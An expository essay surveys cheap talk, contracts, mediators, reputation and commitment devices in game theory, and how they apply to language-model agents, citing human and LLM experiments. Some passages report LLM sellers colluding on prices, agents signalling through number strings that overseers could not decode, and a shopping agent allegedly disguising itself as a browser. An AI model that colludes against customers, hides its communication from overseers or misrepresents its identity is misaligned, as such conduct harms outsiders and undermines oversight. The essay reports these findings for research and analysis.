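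The cut-off has to be at 0.3 because a department on it must be indifferent between the two messages. Its ideal share is 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both 0.15 and 0.65. The same condition at every cut-off makes each range 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N ranges and the shortest has length L, their lengths add up to NL + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. The shortest range has a positive length only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1, and this limits how many messages can be informative.

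| Bias | Most messages possible | Ranges they stand for | Scheduler's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | The exact need | 0 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, 0.47 to 1 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0 to 0.3, 0.3 to 1 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, which conveys nothing | 0 to 1 | 0.083 |

Just two messages remove more than 60% of the loss the scheduler would incur with no information. At every level of bias, the model also has less informative equilibria, including babbling, so the table shows the most that talk can achieve. *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) cites a laboratory test by Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji that gave some support to the main prediction, that messages carry less information as preferences move apart.

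### What people do when they can talk

Between 1989 and 1994, Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross ran the best-known experiments on statements of intent. Pairs of strangers played for money after one or both had made a nonbinding announcement of what they would do. The table gives the share of pairs that coordinated, as Crawford reports it. For the Stag Hunt, it counts only pairs that reached the better equilibrium.

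| Game | No messages | One player announces | Both announce once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 41% | 95% | 55% |
| Stag Hunt | Almost none | 53% | 90% |

Letting both players speak, rather than just one, hurts coordination in the Battle of the Sexes and helps it in the Stag Hunt. In the Battle of the Sexes, the players need something to distinguish them, and having a single speaker provides it, nearly always to the speaker's advantage. Several rounds of two-way talk raised the coordination rate only from 55% to 63%, and Crawford finds the results very close to what Farrell's analysis predicts. In the Stag Hunt, the players want the same outcome but need reassurance. Two-way talk reassures both, while one-way talk leaves the speaker unsure whether the other player is willing.

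Cooper and colleagues' Stag Hunt did not quite satisfy Aumann's assumption, so the 90% does not clearly refute him. He assumed that a player strictly prefers the partner to play A even when planning to play B, but in their game one of the preferences he relied on was only weak. Clark, Kay and Sefton tested both versions and replicated the earlier result with the weak preference. With the strict one, players announced A just as often, but their partners found the announcement far less credible. Crawford concludes that talk reassures people in the Stag Hunt, but that the logic is delicate. Small payoff differences that a designer might overlook can therefore determine whether a message channel works.

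An announcement can also come from outside the game. Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio gave players a public suggestion that nobody had to follow. The coordination rate rose from 40% to 98% when the suggestion was one of three equally good and fair equilibria, but was 16% when it was an unequal one.

Talking helps people a great deal in social dilemmas such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, although in theory it should have no effect. In *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner (1992) had groups draw on a shared resource that paid everyone less the more they overused it. In the version with the strongest temptation to overuse it, groups that could not talk earned about a fifth of the possible gain. Groups that held one discussion earned a little over half, and groups that could talk repeatedly earned almost three quarters, even though nobody could enforce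 their agreements.

Two reviews suggest this is typical. David Sally's *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (1995), which covers experiments from 1958 to 1992, found that discussion raised cooperation by roughly 40 percentage points. Daniel Balliet's *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010) combined 45 comparisons and found an average effect of about one standard deviation, which is large by the standards of psychology. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face conversation and 0.46 for written messages. Software agents mostly exchange text, so the written figure is the closer comparison for them.

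One explanation is that players in these experiments care about more than money. Farrell and Rabin remark that people playing the Prisoner's Dilemma for moderate stakes behave as if it were a coordination game, because each wants to cooperate if the other does. Suppose guilt reduces the payoff for defecting on a cooperative partner from 3 to 3 − g. If g is more than 1, cooperation becomes the best reply to cooperation, and a promise to cooperate is self-committing. If g is more than 2, a player planning to defect no longer gains from a trusting partner, so the promise is also self-signalling. Breaking a promise may itself reduce a player's payoff, in which case the promise is not purely cheap talk. Valley and colleagues reached that conclusion after buyers and sellers who could talk made better deals than the theoretical maximum for self-interested traders with private information.

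These results may not apply to AI agents. Guilt does not affect the choices of a program instructed to maximise its score unless training has produced something that works like guilt, and only tests on the agents can show whether it has.

### Language models in the Stag Hunt

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested a four-player Stag Hunt. Each agent gets 10 points if all four hunt stag, but an agent that hunts stag gets nothing if any other agent hunts hare. Hunting hare always earns 3 points. Relying on three partners is harder than relying on one. If an agent thinks each of the others will independently hunt stag with probability p, it should join them only if p³ is above 0.3, so p must be above about 0.67.

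The experimenters told each agent to maximise its own score, and in some runs let every agent broadcast one word before acting. In groups of four different models, broadcasting raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%. In groups of two pairs, each pair from one model family, it raised cooperation from 52.2% to 100%. The models soon settled on "stag", which made up 73% of messages in cooperative rounds. Vaguer words such as "together" worked less well because they did not name an action.

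This convincingly shows that a tiny channel can be enough. But it doesn't test Aumann's objection, because an agent that hunts hare gets 3 whether or not the others believe its message, so it gains nothing by lying. Clark, Kay and Sefton's results suggest that the rise might have been smaller if hare hunters had benefited from the others' trust.

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) added a liar to the same game. One agent in each group of four always broadcast "stag" but hunted hare. Groups without a liar achieved a full stag hunt in 77% of rounds. The liar made this impossible by design, so its effect is measured by the other three agents' choices, which were 98% stag in the first round and 43% in the second. Some models, including Mixtral and DeepSeek, usually switched to hare permanently once deceived. Qwen and Llama mostly kept trying stag and earned 0.45 points a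 round, against 2.42 for the models that switched.

The liar in this game also hurts itself, since it gets 3 when it could have had 10 by being honest. The experiment therefore shows how a faulty or malicious agent can affect a group with shared interests, not what happens when interests clash. Even when the liar defected only half the time, the group achieved a full hunt in only 12% of rounds.

El Mir and colleagues also limited who could see whose messages. In a ring, where each agent saw only its two neighbours' messages, groups hunted stag together in 5% of rounds if the prompt was explicit about the restriction and in 100% if it was not. The experimenters conjecture that agents told about hidden messages begin to worry about what the unseen players intend. The worry has some basis, because messages in a ring are no longer common knowledge in Lewis's sense. But the prompt that didn't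 mention the restriction also left out the number of players. Even when every agent saw every message, groups succeeded in 70% of rounds with the explicit prompt and 100% with the other, so the wording accounts for at least part of the gap.

### Language models in social dilemmas

Madmoun and Lahlou's second experiment with talk used a game in which interests clash. Each of four agents receives 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and divide it equally, so an agent gets back only 0.4 of each token it contributes, although the group as a whole gains. Agents can then pay 1 token to take 3 from another player. When the agents could talk, contributions rose from 48% to 71% of the tokens, but the average payoff fell from 184.4 to 127.5. Madmoun and Lahlou attribute the fall to the exploitation and punishment of agents that signalled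 cooperation.

They then raised the multiplier to 4. With talk, contributions rose from 55% to 100% and payoffs from 457.9 to 480. At that multiplier, however, each contributed token returns to its owner in full. Agents lose nothing by contributing, which benefits the others, so there is no longer a dilemma. A further test with OpenAI models, in which cooperation went from 0% to 100%, used the same multiplier, so it has the same limitation.

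The payoff figures are also hard to reconcile with the rules. Ten rounds of full contribution at a multiplier of 4 would give each agent 800 tokens, whereas six rounds would give 480. The OpenAI models that stayed silent and contributed nothing earned 192.1, close to the 200 they would have earned by keeping everything for ten rounds. If talking groups played six rounds and silent groups played ten, then talk raised payoffs per round at the lower multiplier from 18.4 to 21.3, and it no longer appears to do harm. The paper says throughout that games lasted ten rounds, so this is only a possibility, but it makes the contribution rates better evidence than the payoffs.

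A much larger study reports more cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma itself. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, ran 19,200 pairs of small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Every pair played one of four games for ten rounds without knowing when the game would end. In half the pairs, both agents sent each other a sentence before each round. The Stag Hunt had the same payoffs as the one in the first section. Snowdrift resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma, except that an agent does better to cooperate if its partner defects. In Harmony, A is dominant and both agents get their best outcome when both play A, so neither kind of failure should arise. The table shows how often both agents played A.

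| Game | Silent pairs | Talking pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 42.2% | 72.3% |
| Snowdrift | 48.3% | 75.3% |
| Stag Hunt | 55.9% | 82.5% |
| Harmony | 57.5% | 83.4% |

The 26-point rise in Harmony is a reason for caution in interpreting the rises in the other games. Agents in Harmony had no disagreement to settle and no doubt to remove, yet talking helped almost as much there as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This is mostly because two of the models kept alternating between actions when they could not talk. About 92% of Qwen's agents and 83% of Granite's switched action after every round in all four games, whatever the incentives. Messages largely stopped this alternation, which made joint A more common.

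The other two models, Falcon and Gemma, played more consistently, so their results better show how talk affects strategy. In the Stag Hunt, they already played A about nine times in ten, and talk changed almost nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, talk raised their use of A by 9 and 11 percentage points, compared with 47 for Qwen. Talk therefore had a modest effect on cooperation, but most of the reported gain came from models that played inconsistently without it.

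Lorè and colleagues also replayed recorded games with the partner's message replaced by unrelated sentences, such as "The sky is blue." For Falcon, the unrelated text reduced the predicted rate of switching as much as the real message did. For Qwen, it had somewhat more than half the real message's effect. Part of the apparent effect of communication may therefore come from having any text in the prompt before the model acts. The replay measured switching, not cooperation, so it cannot show how much of the rise in joint A had the same cause.

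Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, found that talking helped much less. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and gave each agent a cooperative or selfish character that its partner did not know about. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, talking in English lowered cooperation when the characters were mixed and raised it when both were selfish. In ten-round games, it was associated with more cooperation in both kinds of pair. Two cooperative agents cooperated fully in the repeated games whether or not they could talk.

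Several differences in design, probably including the length of the game, could explain why this result differs so much from that of Lorè and colleagues. Suppose two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma agree to cooperate until one defects and to defect ever after. If another round always follows with probability d, keeping the agreement yields 2/(1 − d) in total, while breaking it yields 3 now and 1 in every later round, or 3 + d/(1 − d). Keeping it is at least as good when d is one half or more, so an agent that doesn't know when the game will end can have a reason to keep a promise. Buscemi and colleagues told their agents the number of rounds and measured cooperation in the last one, after which defection could no longer be punished, while Lorè and colleagues averaged cooperation over all ten rounds.

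Model size also matters, at least because it affects how agents play without messages. Small models that alternate between moves for no strategic reason leave messages a lot of room to improve play, whereas Buscemi and colleagues chose GPT-4o because it played these games more predictably. The assigned characters would have reduced the effect of messages further, since each agent had instructions on how to behave before any message arrived. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so the contribution of each is a matter of judgement. Almost all the models in these studies date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may make, believe or break promises differently.

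### Talk between competitors

A seller that charges a high price is like a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both sellers do well if they keep prices high, but each could do better by undercutting the other. In this case, the sellers' failure to cooperate protects customers.

Farrell and Rabin consider two firms that have been competing normally until one says, in effect, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." They read this as a proposal to restrict output until somebody cheats and to compete normally from then on. Like promises in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the proposal is self-committing if the firms care enough about later periods. It is not self-signalling, since a firm that intends to cheat would also like its rival to cut output. The same combination occurs in the Stag Hunt, where talk often works on people despite Aumann's objection. Farrell and Rabin therefore do not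 call such invitations harmless. They point out that antitrust law discourages competitors from talking about prices, and that experiments generally support the law.

Language-model sellers raise a similar concern. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had models sell goods in a simulated market and found that collusion was more likely when the sellers could message each other directly. The tendency to collude varied between models and changed with outside pressures, such as oversight or urgent demands from a superior. Although the market was simulated, the finding is consistent with what the repeated-game argument predicts.

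Preventing agents from talking reduces the risk of collusion but does not remove it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested pricing agents that could not talk to each other and were not told to collude. The agents still set prices above the competitive level. They could see each other's past prices, which can convey a threat or an offer much as a message can.

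A partial restriction is harder to assess. In some runs, Buscemi and colleagues replaced English with strings of ten numbers that had no agreed meaning. Agents told to communicate this way favoured certain numbers. In the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, 0 and 1 made up 82% of the numbers they sent, whereas agents asked for ten numbers with no stated purpose spread their choices almost evenly. The preferred numbers often matched payoffs in the game, but the experimenters could not work out what the strings meant. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs with at least one selfish agent cooperated less when they exchanged numbers than when they used English, so the numbers were not an adequate substitute for English. An overseer reading the log would have seen that the agents were signalling, but could not have told what they had agreed or whether they had agreed on anything.

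## Which mechanisms produce cooperation when interests clash?

Talk doesn't change the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so defection remains the better choice for an agent that cares only about its own score. A mechanism is an added rule that changes what such an agent gains from each action. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives an everyday example of a situation that needs one. A driver waiting for a parking space is blocking the cars behind, and would gladly let them pass, but one of them might take the space. If the other drivers could commit to driving on, the first driver could let them pass without losing the space to them.

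### Four mechanisms in the Prisoner's Dilemma

As before, two cooperators each get a payoff of 2, two defectors each get 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0.

Suppose both agents sign a contract under which a lone defector pays 2 to the agent that cooperated. The lone defector's payoff falls from 3 to 1, and the lone cooperator's rises from 0 to 2. An agent now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever its partner does, so cooperation is dominant. Any transfer t above 1 also makes cooperation dominant, because defecting against a cooperator yields 3 − t, which is less than the 2 from cooperating, and cooperating against a defector yields t, which is more than the 1 from defecting. If both agents cooperate, neither pays anything.

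A mediator is a third party that agents can ask to act for them. Suppose it announces that it will cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. The table shows what an agent gets from each choice.

| Agent's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

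Delegating to the mediator is never worse than either alternative, and it is better than both when the partner also delegates. Unlike the contract, the mediator does not transfer payoffs between the agents.

Agents that interact repeatedly can punish each other without outside help. As the previous section's calculation showed, the threat of permanent retaliation sustains cooperation when the chance of another round is at least 0.5. If that chance is 0.8, an agent that keeps cooperating expects 10 points in total. One that cheats in the first round gets 3 points and expects 4 more from later rounds, for a total of 7. Under permanent retaliation, however, a single misread action ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, is more forgiving and did well in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments.

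Reputation applies the same logic when partners change. An agent that cheats may never meet its victim again, but later partners can see its record and defect against it. To judge the agent correctly, they also need to know whom it defected against. If agent A defects against B because B cheated somebody else, and C sees only that A defected, C will punish A for punishing a cheater. One way to avoid this is to treat every agent as good at first and as bad only once it has defected against a good partner. Agents then cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones. Under this rule, C needs B's record to judge A, and the records of B's earlier partners to judge B.

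### A comparison on language models

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran what they believe is the first experiment to compare such mechanisms on the same AI agents. They used six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. They prompted each model to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral names such as A0 and A1, so that a model would have to work out the game instead of recalling its label. Even so, Gemini identifies "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma" in a published sample of its reasoning. The experimenters matched the models in every combination, three times each, and recorded more than 50,000 decisions.

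The models played four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above. In the Public Goods game, a smaller version of Madmoun and Lahlou's common pot, three players each contribute 1 point or nothing. The multiplier is 1.5, so a contributor gets back only half of its own point. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices are equal, both sellers earn that price. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. A seller therefore earns more by undercutting the other by 1, until both reach 2. In the Trust Game, the first player decides whether to invest 4 more points in the second player's business, which quadruples whatever it receives. The second player then decides whether to share the proceeds.

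The models had to design the contracts and mediators themselves. Each model proposed one, all of them voted, and they then played under the winning proposal. A contract took effect only if every player signed it. In the repeated games, another round followed with a probability of 0.8, and agents saw the last three rounds. One version of the reputation mechanism showed an agent its partner's past games, and a fuller version added the histories of the partner's earlier partners.

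The table scales average payoffs so that 0 is what players get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate. The overall averages and the results after selection come directly from Tewolde and colleagues, and the columns for single games rescale the payoffs they report.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
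| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, basic | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Reputation, fuller | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | Not tested |

Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned step by step. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time but usually kept its point in the Public Goods game. Contracts recovered four fifths of the possible gain. When the models explained their choices under the mechanisms, they mostly cited their own payoffs. These explanations may not reflect what produced the choices, but the pattern suggests that the mechanisms do not depend on goodwill.

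The ranking by overall average hides differences between the games. Repetition did nearly as well as contracts in the Prisoner's Dilemma but far worse in the Public Goods game, where an agent that stops contributing to punish a free rider also hurts the third player. Repetition's lead in the Trust Game shows only that first players invested more often, because once they invest, the two payoffs add up to 20 whether or not the second player shares.

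### What happens when users switch to better models

The last column of the table shows a test called replicator dynamics, which imitates a market where users move to whichever model scores best. All six models start with equal shares of the population. At each of 1,000 steps, a model's share grows or shrinks according to its payoff against the current mix. In the version Tewolde and colleagues used, with fixed scores, a model that scores 1 point more than its only rival would go from half the population to about 52% in one step and 73% in ten. In the actual test, scores change because a model that exploits gullible partners does worse as those partners disappear.

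Without a mechanism, selection removed the more cooperative models and lowered the average from 0.07 to 0.02. Under contracts, mediation and repetition, it removed the models that handled the mechanism badly, and the remaining models cooperated with one another almost completely. GPT-4o, for example, had the lowest average score under all three. The experimenters left reputation out because agents there play in mixed groups, which give no separate scores for each pairing of models.

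The near-perfect scores are good evidence that cooperation can survive ordinary competition between models once a mechanism is in place, but weaker evidence that it can survive deliberate attack. The test only reshuffles the same six general-purpose models, whereas a determined user could train an agent to find loopholes in contracts or to cheat just before its partners stop looking. Tewolde and colleagues leave such agents to future work.

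### Why equal guarantees gave unequal results

The differences between mechanisms are surprising because a theorem by Tewolde and colleagues covers all the mechanisms. If every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, self-interested players with contracts or mediation can reach an equilibrium whose payoffs are as good as that outcome's. The same holds for repetition and the fuller version of reputation if another round is likely enough. The basic version of reputation has a weaker guarantee because its equilibrium may rest on threats that agents would not want to carry out.

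However, the theorem guarantees only that a cooperative equilibrium exists. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. An agent gains nothing by signing a contract that its partner will reject, or by delegating to a mediator that its partner will ignore. In a repeated game, an agent does best to defect if its partner always defects.

The mechanisms differ in how much an agent risks by trying to leave that equilibrium. An agent can sign a sound contract without risk, because the contract binds nobody until all have signed. An agent that delegates alone to the mediator described above still gets 1. Under repetition, an agent that opens by cooperating with a constant defector gets 0 in the first round instead of 1. With a 0.8 chance of another round, two agents that use permanent retaliation expect 10 each, and two constant defectors expect 5 each. If a retaliator meets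 a constant defector, the retaliator expects 4 and the defector 7. These payoffs form a Stag Hunt, so repetition has turned the clash of interests into a problem of reassurance. An agent should open by cooperating only if it thinks there is more than a one-quarter chance that its partner uses retaliation rather than constant defection.

The models' first moves fit this account. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of the Public Goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, even when told that more rounds were likely. Some of their partners then had a reason to retaliate.

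Contracts also let a group rely on its most competent member, because one good contract is enough if the others recognise it. Under repetition, every agent needs a good strategy of its own. In the Public Goods game, 94% of proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did, compared with 81% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Usually at least one proposal won every player's approval, and players signed the winning contract at even higher rates. Mediation worked less well because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was its best choice but still randomised to stay unpredictable. Contracts also pose difficulties for weaker models, and were the only mechanism under which GPT-4o and Qwen fell short of the better equilibrium in a Stag Hunt.

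The poor results for reputation are harder to explain by incentives. Agents cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. The fuller records, which should help agents tell justified punishment from cheating, lowered the average payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, reducing the chance of another round from 0.8 to 0.7 raised the average payoff under basic reputation from 1.41 to 1.54, although this should make cheating more tempting. The prompts presented the fuller records as nested lists of who had played whom, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models handle long histories badly. A short public rating might work better, but they did not test one.

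### When one side can write the contract alone

CoopEval's contracts needed everyone's signature. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) shows how problems can arise when each agent can instead make binding promises by itself, such as "I will pay you if you cooperate". This arrangement seems simpler because the recipient of a payment has no obvious reason to object.

In their example, two agents can each contribute to something that benefits both. Each gets 2 if both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, it gets −1 and the other gets 4. If each promises to pay the other 2 for contributing, neither can gain by withholding its contribution, so the promises appear to solve the problem.

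But if the second agent has made that promise, the first can do better with a different one. It offers to pay the second agent 1.1 for each contribution either of them makes. The first agent now gets 1.8 if both contribute and 2.9 if only the second does, so it will not contribute, because doing so would mean paying another 1.1. The second agent gets 0.1 by contributing alone and 0 by refusing, so it contributes. The first agent has raised its payoff from 2 to 2.9, while the total has fallen from 4 to 3. Because either agent can do this, the original pair of promises is not an equilibrium. Jackson and Wilkie prove that every equilibrium of their example is wasteful, even though promises are public, binding and free to make.

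The harm from unilateral promises depends on the payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues cite the result as if it applied to the Prisoner's Dilemma in general, but in their own version a defector would not gain by promising to pay its partner to keep cooperating alone. The payment would have to exceed 1, leaving the defector with less than the 2 it gets from mutual cooperation.

Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, give an example in which a promise of payment works like a threat. Two drivers approach each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The best joint outcome is for the first to swerve and the second to go straight, which gives the first 1 and the second 2. If only the second swerves, the first gets 2 and the second gets 0. If both go straight, they crash and each gets −10. The first driver now promises to pay the second 20 if the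 first swerves and the second goes straight. That outcome would leave the first driver with −19, which is worse than a crash, so the first driver will go straight. The second driver then has to swerve to avoid a crash, and the first never pays the 20.

Geffner and colleagues analyse two safeguards. In the simpler one, each player votes on whether to keep the promises after all of them are public, and a single veto cancels them all. CoopEval's rule that everyone must sign has much the same effect. Geffner and colleagues consider a veto over other players' binding promises unrealistic in many settings, so they also propose bargaining in small steps. In each step, players may add promises only up to a fixed cap, and they continue only if all agree.

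Suppose a joint project would give one agent 10 points and take 3 from the other, while doing nothing gives both 0. The first agent promises the other 1 point at a time until it has promised 6, so the project would leave them with 4 and 3. If either agent deviates along the way, both do nothing. Each promise is capped so that no single one can destroy this fallback. Geffner and colleagues prove that the method can reach nearly every efficient outcome that improves on an equilibrium for everyone. The agents still have to agree on how to divide the gain, and a default such as an equal split can help.

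### What the mechanisms need

CoopEval's contracts were perfectly enforced. The experiment's software recorded every action and moved the points every time, and no agent could disappear before transferring the points it owed. The score of 0.80 shows what contracts can achieve when enforcement is free and certain. Outside a laboratory, each mechanism depends on different conditions.

| Mechanism | What others must be able to see | Value to transfer | Whose consent | What makes it bind |
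|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Whether each agent kept its side | Yes | Everyone who signs | An enforcer that can collect |
| Mediation | Who has delegated | No | Each agent that delegates | The mediator's control over delegated actions |
| Repetition | The partner's past actions | No | Nobody's | Retaliation by the same partner |
| Reputation | Actions towards earlier partners, and the reasons for them | No | Nobody's | Retaliation by future partners |

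A contract needs a larger transfer to deter defection when the enforcer can miss breaches. If the enforcer catches a lone defector with probability s, a transfer of t deters defection only when s times t is more than 1. The transfer of 2 used above fails if the enforcer misses half of all breaches. If it catches one breach in ten, the transfer has to exceed 10, which is more than three times the most an agent can earn in the game. The contract does little to deter an agent without that much money unless its principal has to pay.

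Transfers also need something that both sides value. CoopEval used points, and companies can use money. But money can't easily compensate for some losses, such as the harm done when an agent reveals its principal's medical records. A mediator avoids this problem because it only coordinates what the agents do.

Designing the right transfer also requires information about payoffs. Jackson and Wilkie assume that every player knows everyone's payoffs, but competitors usually try to hide theirs. Contracts can become unmanageable if each combination of actions has its own payment, since ten agents with two actions each can produce 1,024 combinations. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026) identifies both difficulties in earlier models and proposes a way for agents to learn suitable payments without knowing one another's payoffs. CoopEval kept its contracts short by attaching one payment to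 each action, regardless of what the other players did.

A contract that all parties sign can still leave them with unequal payoffs. In the Public Goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. Claude's score varied widely between runs, so the exact average means little, but its being low fits the experimenters' remark that Claude was sometimes too generous.

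Repetition and reputation work without an enforcer, but they need stable identities, because otherwise a cheat can return under a new name with a clean record. People can do this too, but copying a software agent is far easier than creating a new personal identity or company. If newcomers are trusted by default, an agent that keeps cheating and restarting gets a payoff of 3 every round, but withholding that trust penalizes honest newcomers.

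### Courts, platforms and smart contracts

Courts can hold an agent's principal liable and interpret terms the parties left vague. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had relied on its chatbot's incorrect explanation of a fare rule, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling came more than a year after the conversation, and the award was a few hundred dollars. Such a slow process is better suited to occasional large disputes than to thousands of small bargains a day, and it works only if the injured party can identify the other agent's owner.

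A platform that hosts both agents can act much faster. It can monitor both, hold a deposit until both have done their part, and expel one that cheats. But it still has to recognise the agents it deals with. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent had disguised itself as an ordinary browser on Amazon's site. A platform also has its own interests. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) cites antitrust litigation over Google's advertising auctions as a warning against trusting a single powerful mediator, even one with a long-term reputation to protect.

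Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. They release payments automatically when recorded conditions hold, so the parties don't have to rely on a court or a platform. Sun and colleagues, who work mostly for blockchain organisations, are hopeful about such devices but describe serious weaknesses:

- The program can act only on the information it receives. If an agent falsely reports that it delivered a dataset, the program may release the payment anyway.
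- Whoever decides the order of transactions can see pending ones and insert its own before or after them at the other parties' expense.
- One owner can pose as many agents, which undermines votes and ratings.
- Proving that an agent runs the model it claims to run is costly. In 2023, the available methods made a model the size of GPT-2, already tiny by then, 10 to 20 times slower.

Because such proofs are expensive, most systems instead watch for cheating and penalise it. This fails when a single breach is worth more than the penalty, and Sun and colleagues cite an attack on a lopsided commitment that cost its victims $20 million. ERC-8004, a 2025 proposal for the Ethereum blockchain, sets up public registries of agents' identities, client feedback and checks on their work. Such registries could supply the records needed to judge an agent's reputation, but they don't by themselves stop one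 owner from registering several agents that praise each other.

These examples show enforcement against companies and their software, as well as tools that might support bargains between agents. None shows an outside body enforcing a bargain that two AI agents made on their own, so any judgment of how well that would work rests largely on inference.

An enforcer can also refuse to uphold a harmful agreement. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support collusion, and a contract that makes two sellers keep prices high has the same form as one that makes two robots queue. Courts in most countries will not enforce the sellers' contract, and a platform can ban it. Repeated interaction can sustain cooperation without anyone's approval. This helps where no enforcer exists, but it also makes cooperation that harms outsiders hard to stop.

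## What can commitment devices and surrogate goals do about threats and failed bargains?

An enforcer can hold two agents to a bargain only after they have reached one. Suppose two agents must divide 10 units, and each states a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to 10 or less, each agent gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. Any pair of demands that adds up to exactly 10, such as 5 and 5 or 6 and 4, is an equilibrium, but the agents disagree about which pair is best.

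One agent could use a commitment device. For example, it could hand the negotiation to a program that never asks for less than 6 and let the other agent inspect the program. The other agent then does best to ask for 4. Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to back down.

### How commitments backfire

If both agents bind themselves to 6 before either can inspect the other's program, their demands add up to 12 and both get nothing. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how this could happen to advanced AI systems. Each system locks a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, and the other can verify this only after a delay. By then, neither can change its own commitment.

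Agents may take this risk knowingly. Suppose an agent believes that the other has already bound itself to 6 with probability q, and will otherwise wait and accept whatever is left. Binding itself to 6 gives the agent 6(1 − q) on average, while asking for 4 gives it 4 in either case, so binding is better whenever q is below one third. An agent that sees a binding demand of 6 can no longer get more than 4, so both agents have a reason to commit quickly. If each expects the other to be slow, both bind themselves to 6 and get nothing.

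An agent could promise to withdraw its demand if it clashes with the other agent's. DiGiovanni doubts that this solves the problem, because an agent known to back down encourages others to make high demands. The agent may therefore decide that an unconditional commitment is safer.

### Promises that depend on the other side's promise

Programs that can read each other's code can put commitment to better use. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) recall McAfee's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used so far, two copies get 2 each, and anyone who submits a different program against it gets at most 1.

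The same idea works for splitting the 10 units. Suppose both agents submit the program "If the other agent's code is identical to mine, ask for 5; otherwise ask for 6." They get 5 each. An agent that switches to a different program faces a demand of 6 and gets at most 4, so neither has a reason to switch.

But agents can also use conditional programs to support an uneven split. If the agents demand 6 and 4 when their programs recognise each other, and one unit more each when they don't, neither gains by switching programs. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes this as a general problem. Many results show that commitments can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it can secure alone, but not how the players would agree on one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both sides expect mutual defection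 without a deal, so both see cooperation as a gain. When several deals are possible, each side may expect, or pretend to expect, its favourite outcome even without a deal.

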